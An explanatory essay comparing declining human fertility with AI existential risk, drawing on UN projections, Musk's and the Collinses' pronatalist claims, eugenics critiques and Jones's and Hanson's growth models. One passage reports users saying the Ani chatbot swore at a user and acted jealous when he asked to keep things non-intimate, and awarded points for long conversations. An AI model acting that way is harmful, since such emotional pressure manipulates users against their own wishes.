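# Is declining human fertility a greater threat to civilization than AI risk?

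## What the two threats are, and what demographers expect

Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere, and most people now live in countries where parents have too few children to replace themselves. AI has advanced quickly over the same years, and some researchers fear that it could end human life or human control of the future. Elon Musk and others think low birth rates are a greater danger to civilization than AI, while their critics think the reverse.

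The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. Because it is based on one year's births, it can fall when women postpone having children and recover when they have them later. Completed fertility, the number of children that women of about 50 have had, is more reliable. But it is known decades too late to use in forecasts, as the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explained in a 2026 interview with Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

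The replacement rate is the total fertility rate that keeps a population stable without migration, about 2.1 children per woman where child mortality is low. It is slightly above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and because some girls die before they can have children. If fertility stays below this rate, each generation is smaller than the last, and the sustained decline is called depopulation.

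In this debate, AI risk means the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Disempowered people might survive, but they would no longer decide what happens to them. The term doesn't cover other real harms, such as lost jobs and AI-assisted fraud.

### Four meanings of "threat to civilization"

People who call low fertility a threat to civilization may mean any of four outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is an end to innovation, in which humanity survives but has too few researchers to keep finding new ideas, so living standards stagnate. The economist Charles Jones modelled this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?*. The third is the replacement of one culture by others, in which a nation or way of life disappears but humanity survives. The fourth is the hardship of an ageing society, with fewer workers for each pensioner.

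These outcomes differ greatly in likelihood and severity. Population ageing is close to certain. The UN projects that by the late 2070s, people aged 65 and over will outnumber children under 18 worldwide. Extinction through low birth rates is centuries away by any estimate, if it happens at all. AI risk, as defined above, is about extinction or something nearly as final, so anyone comparing the two fairly has to specify which fertility outcome they mean and not switch from pension deficits to extinction partway through.

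### The projections

The newest official forecast is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still listed as its flagship edition in October 2026. In its central projection, the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100. The UN's demographers put the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% in 2013. Since 2013, births have been lower than they expected in some of the largest countries, especially China.

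The demographers' projections depend heavily on what they assume about fertility. They estimate the world rate at 2.25 births per woman in 2024 and expect it to reach 2.1 in the late 2040s. They assume further decline where large families are still common. Where women have fewer than two children and the country meets some other conditions, they assume a slight rebound, but not to replacement level. For the 24 countries whose populations have already peaked and that have fewer than 1.4 births per woman, they estimate that the chance of returning to 2.1 within 30 years ranges from 0.1% or less in China and South Korea to 1.5% in Jamaica.

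Fernández-Villaverde, of the University of Pennsylvania, thinks even this is too high. He argues that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023, partly because the global replacement rate is higher than the usual 2.1. He set out the calculation in The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here*. In Britain, a woman needs an average of 2.06 children to have one daughter. Dividing by 0.98, the chance that a girl lives to her reproductive years, gives 2.1. Worldwide, selective abortion raises the 2.06 to about 2.08, and the chance of survival is only 0.94, so replacement is 2.08 / 0.94, or 2.21. After adjusting the UN's figures for countries where births were lower than the UN had estimated, he put world fertility in 2023 at 2.18.

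That is a gap of 0.03 births per woman, and data from parts of sub-Saharan Africa are too poor to settle it. Fernández-Villaverde grants that the true year may have been 2022 or 2024. His later paper *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) says only that humanity is "likely" below replacement as of 2026.

The exact date of the crossing matters much less than the path afterwards, where the two forecasts differ. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that world population will begin to fall in 2055. His paper with Norrick forecasts a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. That peak is three decades earlier and 1.3 billion people lower than the UN's, though Fernández-Villaverde points out that his path nearly matches the UN's own low-fertility scenario.

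He attributes the UN's caution to institutional habit, since its population division spent decades warning of too many people. He may be right, but birth counts are better evidence than a claim about motives. Aris reports that births in recent data for 37 countries fell about 1.65 million, or 9.3%, short of the UN's projections. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found 219 downward national trends and none levelling off.

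Other forecasters also expect more countries to reach very low fertility than the UN does. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares three sets of projections for 130 countries and territories. Its own neural network projects that 58 of them will be below 1.3 births per woman by 2038, compared with 57 in the Global Burden of Disease study, a large health-research project, and 42 in the UN's projections. So the UN's central projection looks somewhat high, and a population peak well before the 2080s is a serious possibility.

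### Why population keeps growing after fertility falls

The world may already be below replacement, but demographers expect its population to grow for another 30 years or more because of what they call momentum. The number of births depends on how many women there are as well as how many children each has. The large generations born when families were bigger are still having children, and are not yet old enough to die in large numbers. Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of a couple with one child. They have not replaced themselves, but their family has grown by one and will shrink only when the grandparents die.

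The UN expects the number of women aged roughly 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79% of population growth through 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to the world's youthful age structure.

Population momentum can also prolong a decline. The UN projects that in countries whose populations have already peaked, the number of women of reproductive age will fall by a third by 2054, so even a strong recovery in family size would leave these populations shrinking for decades. To prevent the decline, a government would have to act about a generation before its population starts to fall.

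### Could low fertility end the species?

If world population stood at 10 billion and fertility settled at one child per woman, roughly China's present rate, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. Ten billion halved 33 times is about one, so with 25 years to a generation, the last person would be born about 830 years later.

More generally, at a constant fertility rate *f*, each generation is about *f*/2.1 times as large as the one before. After *g* generations, 10 billion people become 10 billion × (*f*/2.1)^*g*. Using 2.1 instead of 2 shortens the timetable slightly.

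| Constant fertility rate | Each generation relative to the last | Years from 10 billion people to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (near the UN's figure for 2100) | 86% | about 3,700 |
| 1.6 (United States today) | 76% | about 2,100 |
| 1.0 (roughly China today) | 48% | about 780 |
| 0.75 (roughly South Korea today) | 36% | about 560 |

*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), a paper on whether low birth rates could be what stops civilizations from lasting, sets the extinction threshold at 10,000 people, since a species would be in trouble long before it was down to one member. At a fertility rate of 1.0, the world's population would fall to that threshold in about 470 years. In a chapter addressed to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that a much smaller population could succumb to a disaster that a larger one would survive.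 On this view, low fertility is dangerous mainly because it makes humanity more vulnerable to other dangers.

Still, almost nobody expects a world fertility rate of 1.0 to last for 33 generations, and none of the main projections has the world rate falling that low at all. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who are among the more pessimistic forecasters, guess that East Asia will stay near 1, Latin America around 1.2 and Northern Europe perhaps near 1.5, with very religious societies holding at 1.8. Family habits also can't be forecast reliably over 830 years, which is about the time since the Third Crusade.

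Selection also matters, because a community that keeps having large families while everyone else dwindles becomes a growing share of humanity, and eventually most of it. The Amish are the usual example. A group of 300,000 that doubled every generation would number almost 10 billion after 15 generations, or 375 years. The economist Dean Spears, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), is unconvinced, because children would have to stay in the group and keep having large families for centuries. The French Catholics of Quebec once had some of the largest families anywhere and no longer do. In India, fertility is falling among both Hindus and Muslims, in towns and in villages. His evidence is persuasive about the next hundred years but much weaker against the 830-year sum, because a single exception would be enough over that span, and Spears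 concedes that he cannot rule one out.

The most alarming projection in the literature is in *Human Extinction*, where Swanson and Tayman (2025) calculate that humans could be gone by 2394. They found that the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 dropped by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assumed it would drop by another 7.5% every five years until births ceased. The calculation is correct, but there is no reason to believe that one five-year change, which happened to span a pandemic, will repeat for nearly three centuries. They also note that two earlier long-range studies reported no extinction.

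IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives a more useful picture of the long run, with projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a demographer at an Austrian research institute. In the central scenario, fertility converges on 1.75 children per woman and the world has about 4.2 billion people in 2300, 58% fewer than in 2100. Other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Nobody knows which differences in fertility will last, and even small ones compound, so the highest projection grows from 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 to 16 times the lowest in 2300.

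### How worried are demographers?

When Musk called population collapse a bigger risk than global warming in 2022, demographers told CNN that world population was still growing and should not collapse any time soon (Christensen, *Elon Musk thinks the population will collapse. Demographers say it's not happening*). Joseph Chamie, a consulting demographer who had worked at the UN, said Musk was "better off making cars". The demographers were right about the near term, but population momentum would keep the total rising for decades even if fertility were already far too low, so we can infer little about the next century from present growth.

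"Collapse" is a poor word for the speed of population decline. Moldova, whose population has shrunk faster than any other country's this century, has lost roughly 1% of its people a year since 2000, according to F&D (2025), the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Western Europe lost 4% or more a year during the Black Death. Even a population that halved every 25 years would shrink by less than 3% a year.

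Some economists think a modest decline in fertility could raise living standards. In *Science* in 2014, Ronald Lee, Andrew Mason and colleagues used accounts from 40 countries of what people earn and consume at each age. They found that government budgets do best with fertility well above replacement, because young workers pay for pensions. But families bear most of the cost of children, and a growing workforce needs more buildings and machines. When the researchers included those costs, consumption per person was highest with fertility somewhat below replacement, while very low fertility reduced it. This is strong evidence against the worry about ageing, at least where fertility is around 1.8 rather than 0.8. The study did not address whether a shrinking world would produce too few new ideas.

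In its 2025 report on the state of world population, the UN Population Fund focused on a different problem, that many people have fewer children than they want, often because they cannot afford more. On this view, the remedy is to remove the obstacles, whatever effect that has on national fertility. In some places, doing so might not raise fertility much. Thompson cites survey research from China in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023.

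Spears and his co-author Michael Geruso are the most worried of the mainstream researchers. In *After the Spike* (2025) they argue that depopulation is the likeliest future and would be a serious loss. Spears does not claim to know the birth rate even 10 or 20 years ahead, but he says that if the world average falls below two births per woman and stays there, depopulation will follow. At the American rate of 1.6, he says, the world might be down to 2 billion people in 300 years. He expects depopulation because world fertility has been falling since at least 1800, when it was around six, and because lifetime births have not climbed back to two in any of the 26 countries where they have fallen below 1.9.

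Spears admits that evidence from twenty-six countries over a few decades cannot establish a law, but the sceptics have no counterexample. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 paper. They expect a small rebound as women who postponed births have them later, and little more without a large change in society. They add that AI or a change in the population's make-up could alter this entire forecast.

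Why it would be a loss is more debatable. Spears argues that people benefit from the existence of strangers, since a discovery made in France is useful in Canada, and a smaller world would have fewer such discoveries to share. Fernández-Villaverde sees some gains as well, including less pressure on natural resources and a chance to rebuild cities that grew too fast. Spears also distinguishes his concern from that of people who fear for their own nation or race, some of whose views he calls "really awful stuff". He points out that migration can make up for a shortage of births in one country but not in the world as a whole.

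## Musk and the Collinses on why birth rates come first, and their critics

Elon Musk is the best-known person to put low birth rates ahead of AI, but his original claim applied only if AI turned out well. In August 2019 he debated Jack Ma, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, at an AI conference in Shanghai. According to Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019), Musk said the biggest problem in 20 years would be population collapse, "assuming there's a benevolent AI".

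Musk later dropped the condition. In December 2021 he called the falling birth rate "one of the biggest risks to civilization", as Hou (2021) reported in *Elon Musk believes ‘civilization will crumble’ if people don’t have more babies*. In June 2022 he wrote, "It's a bigger risk than AI, so I'd put it at #1." He added that humanity would cease to exist if the trends continued, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries* (2022). He also said on the Full Send Podcast that population collapse was the biggest threat to mankind, as Young reported in *Elon Musk says 'the biggest threat' mankind is currently facing*. But the June 2022 post appears to be the last time he compared falling birth rates with AI by name.

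Musk's statements about AI have become more dramatic. In October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. She reminded him that he had once given a 10% to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said the risk was "not zero" but that he had decided to look on the bright side, and when she asked about the figure again, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

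Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that Musk had given him the same 10% to 20% estimate, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). This account is second-hand, and Musk may have given him the estimate much earlier. In October Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that AI might still threaten humanity's existence and that no one person could stop the race to build it. He hopes to make AI safer by training it to be curious and seek the truth, so that it finds human civilization worth keeping, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

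These views are hard to reconcile with the June 2022 ranking. Even on pessimistic assumptions, low birth rates would take centuries to end the species, so a 10% chance of annihilation by AI would be far more urgent. Permanently losing control to AI within ten years would also count as AI risk, even if the machines treated people well. Musk seems to expect that outcome and to find it tolerable, because he thinks the most likely result is "incredible abundance for all".

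Musk may still hold the 2019 condition but no longer state it. Or he may rank dangers by how certain they are, which would put falling birth rates first because they are already happening. Neither reading supports the claim that low fertility is the greater risk once the size of the loss is also considered.

### Robots as a substitute for people

Musk also expects machines to do much of the work that people who are never born would have done. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that humanoid robots would outnumber humans within three to five years and said they could ease the shortage of carers in ageing societies. According to TMTPost's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Outnumber Humans*, his formula for economic output is the average productivity of robots multiplied by the number of robots, with no term for people.

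Musk has made the same argument about public debt, which ageing makes harder to pay. In February 2026 he said the United States was certain to go bankrupt without AI and robotics (Jason Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*). In October he said his time cutting federal spending had convinced him nobody could fix the deficit from inside government (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*).

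If Musk is right about robots, shortages of researchers and of workers to support pensioners stop being much of a threat. The remaining dangers, which his recent posts are about, are the loss of particular cultures and, in the very long run, extinction. "Humans are disappearing," he wrote in August 2026 about Singapore, where the total fertility rate is 0.87, according to AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026). One person who replied largely agreed with him but wondered whether he was adding to the problem by mass-producing robots. In October he wrote that many cultures were dying out, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Маск заявил о вымирании многих культур* (2026).

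### Will AI companions raise or lower the birth rate?

In August 2025 Musk predicted that AI would raise the birth rate, even though he also expected it to "one-shot the human limbic system" (gaming slang for defeating the brain's emotional system with a single blow). He wrote that "we're gonna program it that way" but did not explain how.

A month earlier, Musk's company xAI had released two sexually explicit chatbot companions, Ani and Valentine. Musk has said that such companions will help people strengthen their real-world connections, according to Conger's 2025 New York Times report, *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*. The technology site Futurism objected that chatbots are more likely to isolate people. It added that people in rich societies tend to have fewer children because children cost more there. This is also a problem for anyone who expects abundance from AI to raise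 birth rates again.

The evidence so far is a few users' stories. One man who talked with Ani every day told Conger he had chosen to invest time in the chatbot the way he might have invested it in real people. A married man said Ani swore at him and acted jealous when he asked to keep their conversations non-intimate. But a woman who sometimes spent hours a day with Valentine said she had become happier and more creative, and the founder of a rival company said many of his users were divorced or widowed. Some of them may be using a chatbot to ease loneliness rather than to replace a partner.

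None of these people said anything about having or not having a child, so their stories can't settle the matter. A useful study would follow users and similar non-users for several years and count relationships and births. Until someone does that, the objection seems more plausible than Musk's prediction, because Ani and Valentine award points for long conversations, and users who spend an evening earning them don't meet anyone that evening. But chatbots can't explain the decline so far, most of which happened before they existed.

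### The Collinses' case

Malcolm and Simone Collins, a married couple who run the Pronatalist Foundation, have developed the argument in more detail than Musk. They wrote one version for effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. *Demographic Collapse* (Collins and Collins, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post with some sections contributed by a user called hath, begins with South Korea. At 0.7 children per woman, 100 Koreans would have 35 children, about 12 grandchildren and about 4 great-grandchildren.

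They expect economies to break down long before that, because governments have borrowed money and promised pensions on the assumption of growth. Suppose a city spends half its budget on debt and pensions. If its tax revenue falls by 30%, it still owes the same amount, so the money left for everything else drops from 50% of the original budget to 20%, a cut of 60%. They cite Detroit, which lost hundreds of thousands of residents and went bankrupt with $18 billion in debt, about half of it for pensions, retirees' healthcare and other obligations to workers.

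The arithmetic is right, but Detroit is a weak precedent. As the Collinses acknowledge, its industry collapsed first and people then left, which is different from a shortage of births. The argument also depends on productivity growing slowly. When Greenberg (2023) interviewed the couple for *Why are birth rates plummeting?*, Malcolm Collins said the number of workers had grown exponentially but output per worker only linearly. Greenberg pointed out that growth of 1% a year is also exponential, and Collins replied that it looks linear next to population growth.

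Whether that reply is good enough depends on the country. If American fertility stayed at 1.6, the population would eventually shrink by about 1% a year without migration, and ordinary productivity growth could make up for it. At South Korea's fertility rate, a population would shrink by about 4% a year, faster than productivity usually grows in a rich country. Malcolm Collins's forecast that most developed economies will collapse is therefore much too broad, although South Korea has good reason to worry.

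Simone Collins told Greenberg that the couple worried less about a smaller world population than about a loss of variety, perhaps a future with only five dominant cultures. In the forum post they call this a "cultural mass extinction" and propose a list of endangered groups that would include Koreans, Italians and the Parsis, a community of about 50,000 people with a fertility rate of 0.89.

They also worry about who will replace these groups. Within any population, they argue, people who are poorer or more opposed to women's rights tend to have more children, so such people may make up a growing share of later generations. They also cite twin research that attributes about 40% of political affiliation to genes, and infer that if tolerant, secular people have few children, the dispositions behind those traits will become rarer. They propose that families who share their values have many children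 and raise them in a culture that lasts. Eight children in each generation for eleven generations would give one family about 8.6 billion descendants.

As with the Amish, this works only if the children stay. The blogger Scott Alexander has estimated that 80% of children leave Quiverfull, a movement of very religious Americans who often have ten or more children. At that rate, two of a couple's ten children stay, and the movement barely replaces itself. The Collinses answer that those who leave take their disposition to leave with them, so each generation will be more inclined to stay.

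That may be true over centuries, but attitudes can change much faster than gene pools. A reply under the post cites research by Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese, who found that differences in fertility had added 17% to the number of American adults opposed to same-sex marriage between 2004 and 2018, raising it from 46.9 million to 54.8 million. Over roughly the same years, public support for same-sex marriage about doubled.

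### What the Collinses concede about AI

The Collinses' case for putting birth rates first assumes that someone solves AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Their forum post concedes that demographic collapse "will not matter" if nobody does. Malcolm Collins made the same concession on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, writing that collapsing birth rates were probably a big deal "assuming we solve AI alignment". Musk set the same condition in 2019.

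Someone replied that even this conceded too little. They argued that if transformative AI comes soon, either it goes badly and nobody is left to care about birth rates, or it goes well and aligned AI can solve the problem just as quickly. On this view, long-term problems unrelated to AI are worth worrying about only if AI is delayed.

In the forum post's section on AI as a possible "deus ex machina", the Collinses point out that earlier technology could only raise each worker's productivity, whereas AI can also increase the number of workers, even if it is not conscious. But when a commenter objected that AI would probably make demographic collapse irrelevant, a reply written as "we" said that "AI can fix it" was not an adequate answer, because people could say the same about climate change or the existential risk from AI itself. The reply added that it was safer to assume AI would lighten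 the labour load somewhat.

This is a fair answer to people who merely hope that AI will help, but a weak one to those with reasons to expect transformative AI within 20 years. To rebut that forecast, the Collinses need a different forecast. They also wrote early enough that their examples of automation were the image generator DALL-E 2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

The cultural argument is stronger than the economic one. Automation could fund Korean pensions, but it would not replace the people who keep Korean culture alive, and even a beneficial AI might not be able to revive a way of life after the last people who practised it had died. Cultures take generations to disappear, however, so little would be lost before AI transformed the world if that happened within a decade or two, and the Collinses' case is strongest if AI is slow to arrive.

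The Collinses' more recent comments are more about AI's opponents than its dangers. In *Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?*, a 2026 episode of their podcast, Based Camp, they called the anti-AI movement "Woke 3.0" and described it as a performative, angry rejection of the technology. They may well be right about some of the people who post against AI, but that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### The eugenics charge

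Critics say tech pronatalism has brought back some ideas from eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. Governments in the twentieth century used eugenics to justify forced sterilization and, in Nazi Germany, murder.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the broadest version of the charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics and that the effort to build AI at least as capable as humans continues the eugenicists' attempt to perfect humanity.

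Torres has also pointed to a 2002 paper in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher central to longtermism, listed "dysgenic pressures" among possible existential risks. Bostrom worried that less intellectually gifted people might have more children until civilization could no longer sustain itself. But he played down the risk, noting that IQ scores had been rising, and he thought evolution was so slow that other developments would make the question moot. People who put AI first now make much the same argument to pronatalists.

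The charge also concerns a current practice, embryo selection. Couples who use IVF can pay a company to estimate each embryo's genetic risk of disease, and sometimes its likely intelligence, before they choose which to implant. The Collinses have screened their own embryos this way, and their forum post suggests that more screening might make the world better off. In 2024 HOPE not hate, a British anti-racism group, published an undercover investigation of a network promoting race science, the discredited idea that races differ in innate intelligence. The group's reporter also recorded staff at Heliospect Genomics, an American company that offered to predict embryos' IQ.

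The Collinses reject the charge. When commenters on the forum accused them of genetic determinism and ethnonationalism, Simone Collins replied that she and her husband were only pointing out that traits are heritable, and that they wanted a future with many ethnicities and cultures. They have denied trying to ensure that "the right" people have children. Malcolm Collins told Greenberg that their concern for disappearing groups could not be code for white Christians, because white Christians' birth rates in the United States were holding up better than those of black or Hispanic Americans. The couple also say they oppose coercion and want to help people who already want large families. They fear that authoritarian governments will force women to have children if nobody finds a gentler remedy.

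The charge combines claims about history, about who belongs to these movements and about what the demographic argument assumes. The history is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped found modern statistics, were also eugenicists, and nobody rejects correlation coefficients for that reason.

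The movements share some members too. Malcolm Collins describes himself on the forum as "a long-time EA" who wants to preserve effective altruists' "sociological profile". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds research on AI risk, awarded the couple's organization $482,000 in 2022. But many effective altruists rejected the argument. At one point the post's score was −38, and one commenter called its rhetoric essentialist and elitist. The overlap is a reason to look carefully at what particular people want, but it does not make them wrong about population.

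Most of the demographic argument does not depend on eugenic premises, and whether it does is what matters most for the ranking. Dean Spears's worry about lost discoveries would be the same whoever had the children. The Collinses' point about debts and pensions does not depend on genetics either, nor does their wish to keep many cultures alive, since parents can pass on a culture to adopted children.

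Their argument about who will inherit the future, by contrast, assumes that tolerance and openness are partly genetic and that it would be bad if people with those genes had too few children. The forum post describes susceptibility to ideas that lower birth rates as "essentially a terminal genetic condition". Encouraging births among people with a favoured disposition, partly to preserve their genes, is eugenics by the ordinary definition, even if it is voluntary and its advocates wish every other group well. The critics are right about this part of the Collinses' case, but someone can reject it and still think that low birth rates are a serious danger.

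The TESCREAL label also doesn't show which danger is greater, because Gebru and Torres apply it both to Musk and to longtermists who rank AI first. They think that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau argues that tech leaders often see a false choice between limitless prosperity and complete collapse, and that some will go to extremes to avoid the collapse (Fortune, 2026). Her argument is a good reason to distrust drastic remedies for either problem, but it doesn't show how likely each one is.

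## Whether fewer people means less innovation, and whether AI can replace them

The economic case for putting birth rates first is based mostly on Dean Spears's worry that a world with fewer people would make fewer discoveries for everyone to share. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones of Stanford University works out how this would affect living standards if the population kept shrinking.

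### Jones's model

In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge, *A*, is proportional to the number of people, *N*, so a constant population produces constant growth forever. Jones then lets the population shrink at a constant rate, η. The growth rate of knowledge shrinks at the same rate, and knowledge levels off at

*A*₀ × exp(*g*/η)

where *A*₀ is today's knowledge and *g* is its growth rate today. If *g* and η are both 1% a year, knowledge stops at about 2.7 times today's level, and so does income per person.

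If a population shrinks by 1% a year, its members and their descendants will together live only as many more years as a population that stayed at today's size would live in a century. They can therefore make only as much progress as the constant population would make in those 100 years.

Ideas also seem to get harder to find, since researchers make the easy discoveries first. Jones represents this by dividing the growth rate by *A*^β, so growth slows as knowledge accumulates. The ceiling becomes *A*₀ × (1 + β*g*/η)^(1/β). Evidence from several industries suggests that β is about 3, which puts the ceiling at about 1.6 times today's level. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the same evidence suggests that β is about 2 and the ceiling is about 1.9 times today's level.

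| Population decline per year | World fertility that would roughly produce it | Ceiling if ideas stay equally easy to find | Ceiling if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.85 | 7.4 times today's level | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 3% | 1.0 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

All these ceilings are above today's level. In the outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet", the last people would be richer than people are now, unless they forgot what earlier generations had learned. The loss would also build up slowly. With β at 3, if the population fell 1% a year for a century, income would end up about 10% lower than if the population had stayed constant. In the simplest version, it would be about 30% lower.

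In the model, the harm comes from continual population decline. A population that stabilized, even at 2 billion people, would keep getting richer without limit, though more and more slowly.

Jones also argues that governments could wait too long to act. Parents in his model don't consider that their child's ideas might benefit strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. A government could correct this with subsidies. But as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, one more person's ideas add proportionally less to what is already known. With Jones's preferred numbers, once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

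At GovAI's 2020 webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* (Chad is Charles Jones), the Oxford economist Philip Trammell said this was important for anyone hoping to influence the far future, because it offered a chance to put civilization permanently on a better path. He added that preventing AI from wiping out humanity would have the same kind of permanent benefit, although economists had not modelled it. The two deadlines are far apart, however. If productivity now grows by 1% a year and the population starts shrinking by 0.5% a year, the point of no return is about 235 years away under Charles Jones's equations.

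Jones says his results are "not a forecast". He leaves out AI, medical advances that might nearly eliminate death, and the possibility that high-fertility groups will come to make up most of the population. He doubts that better education could make up for a smaller population, because every future generation would have to get more than the last out of the same years of schooling.

A larger share of people could also become researchers, since many talented people in poor countries have no chance to do research today. Doubling that share would offset about 70 years of 1% annual population decline. The share can't keep rising forever, but raising it could postpone the problem by generations. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which adds physical capital to a similar model, also describes a case in which productivity outpaces a falling population if research is effective enough.

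### Hanson's case that low fertility is a symptom

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more pessimistic. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that innovation "grinds to a halt" as economies shrink. He reasons that the rate of innovation depends on the size of the economy, so an economy at 30% of its peak size will innovate at no more than 30% of its former rate. He adds that it would lose economies of scale, and that people would patch up ageing systems because replacing them would cost too much.

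A reader objected that innovation would only slow down. In Jones's model, growth never quite reaches zero, so the reader is right about any particular year, but Hanson is right that total future growth is limited.

Others doubt that population matters so much. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Robert Boyd, who studies how cultures evolve. Boyd thinks modern research institutions depend much less on population size than village inventors did, and he would worry more about a population of 100,000 than one of several billion. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But the economics assumes the link between people and ideas, and the history of invention supports that link only unevenly. Britain, for example, began the Industrial Revolution with far fewer people than China had. Innovation clearly depends partly on population, but nobody has shown that population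 will be what limits it most.

Hanson's interest in innovation led him to ask why fertility was falling. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says the immediate causes are shared norms, such as giving each child a great deal of attention and becoming a parent later in life. He thinks these norms spread because of cultural drift, his term for shared norms changing in ways that selection no longer corrects.

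People copy customs from each other, and in the past a group with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Hanson says that how well this process works depends on four things:

- **The number of separate cultures.** In 1700 there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. Nation-states merged them into a hundred or two, and the world's elites now share roughly one.
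- **The strength of selection.** Peasants lived close to starvation, so a bad custom could finish off a village. Rich, peaceful societies can keep a bad custom for generations.
- **The speed at which circumstances change.** The world economy used to double about every thousand years and now doubles in less than 20.
- **The speed at which cultures change themselves.** People once tried to live as their parents had. Since about 1900, youth movements and activists have changed norms on purpose, but seldom with survival in mind.

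Hanson compares this to driving faster on a road with more bends and poorer visibility. The history is broadly right, but it doesn't establish that drift caused the fall in fertility. Contraception and women's paid work could also explain why birth rates fell in so many places at once.

### What Hanson expects to lose

Hanson's best guess is that falling fertility will lead to something like the fall of Rome. Population would decline first, then the economy, then innovation. Societies would become less liberal because they would no longer need openness to keep up with their rivals. Eventually, insular groups with large families would replace the present civilization, much as he says Christians replaced pagan Rome after their numbers doubled every 20 years for three centuries.

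His candidates are the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Orthodox Jews. There are now 400,000 Amish, and he says they would dominate after another couple of centuries of such doubling. But 200 years of it would produce only about 410 million of them.

Hanson admires both groups but says they don't value open intellectual inquiry, which he values most in his own culture. He expects them to eventually develop large-scale trade and a shared culture of their own, and then to decline for the same reasons. Hanson (October 2026) wrote that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find new ways to adapt.

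Ivan suggested that high-fertility groups might keep supplying secular society with new members, as religious communities in Israel do. Migrants from the countryside similarly sustained European cities for centuries, even though more people died in those cities than were born there. Hanson answered that people leave strict communities because a large, rich civilization attracts them, and that it will attract them much less once it has shrunk. That is plausible for a very late stage of decline, but newcomers could delay that stage for a long time.

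Hanson doesn't expect any of this to end in extinction. When Ivan said that many of his friends worried more about extinction in the next hundred years, Hanson replied that those risks were smaller than they believe. His main argument in the interview was that few people, even among intellectuals, expect extinction soon, which is weak evidence about a new technology. Ivan later wrote that, compared with a one-in-six chance of everyone dying this century, Hanson's future was "positively relaxing". If the two futures were equally likely, almost anyone would choose Hanson's, so his case for worrying more about fertility depends on AI risk being very small.

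### AI as Hanson's remedy

Hanson told Ivan that AI could make up for the shortage of people, because companies can copy as many AIs as the economy can support. Competition would then push the AIs' wages down to subsistence, and selection among them would be strong again. But strong selection is only one of his four conditions. AIs that learn their values from people might all share one culture, take up human activism, and face a world that changes even faster. And if safety rules forced AIs' values to follow human ones, Hanson said, AIs would decline along with human culture.

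He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a short post online by late July 2026. He thinks profit-seeking firms would try many ways of living and drop the ones that failed, but that people will not let firms run families or governments. People may let firms shape AIs, though, so competition among AIs could end cultural drift if roughly human-level AI arrives before civilization falls. He thinks people might prevent this by loving AIs so much that they give them rights and shield them from the market, or by fearing them so much that they require AIs to share human values.

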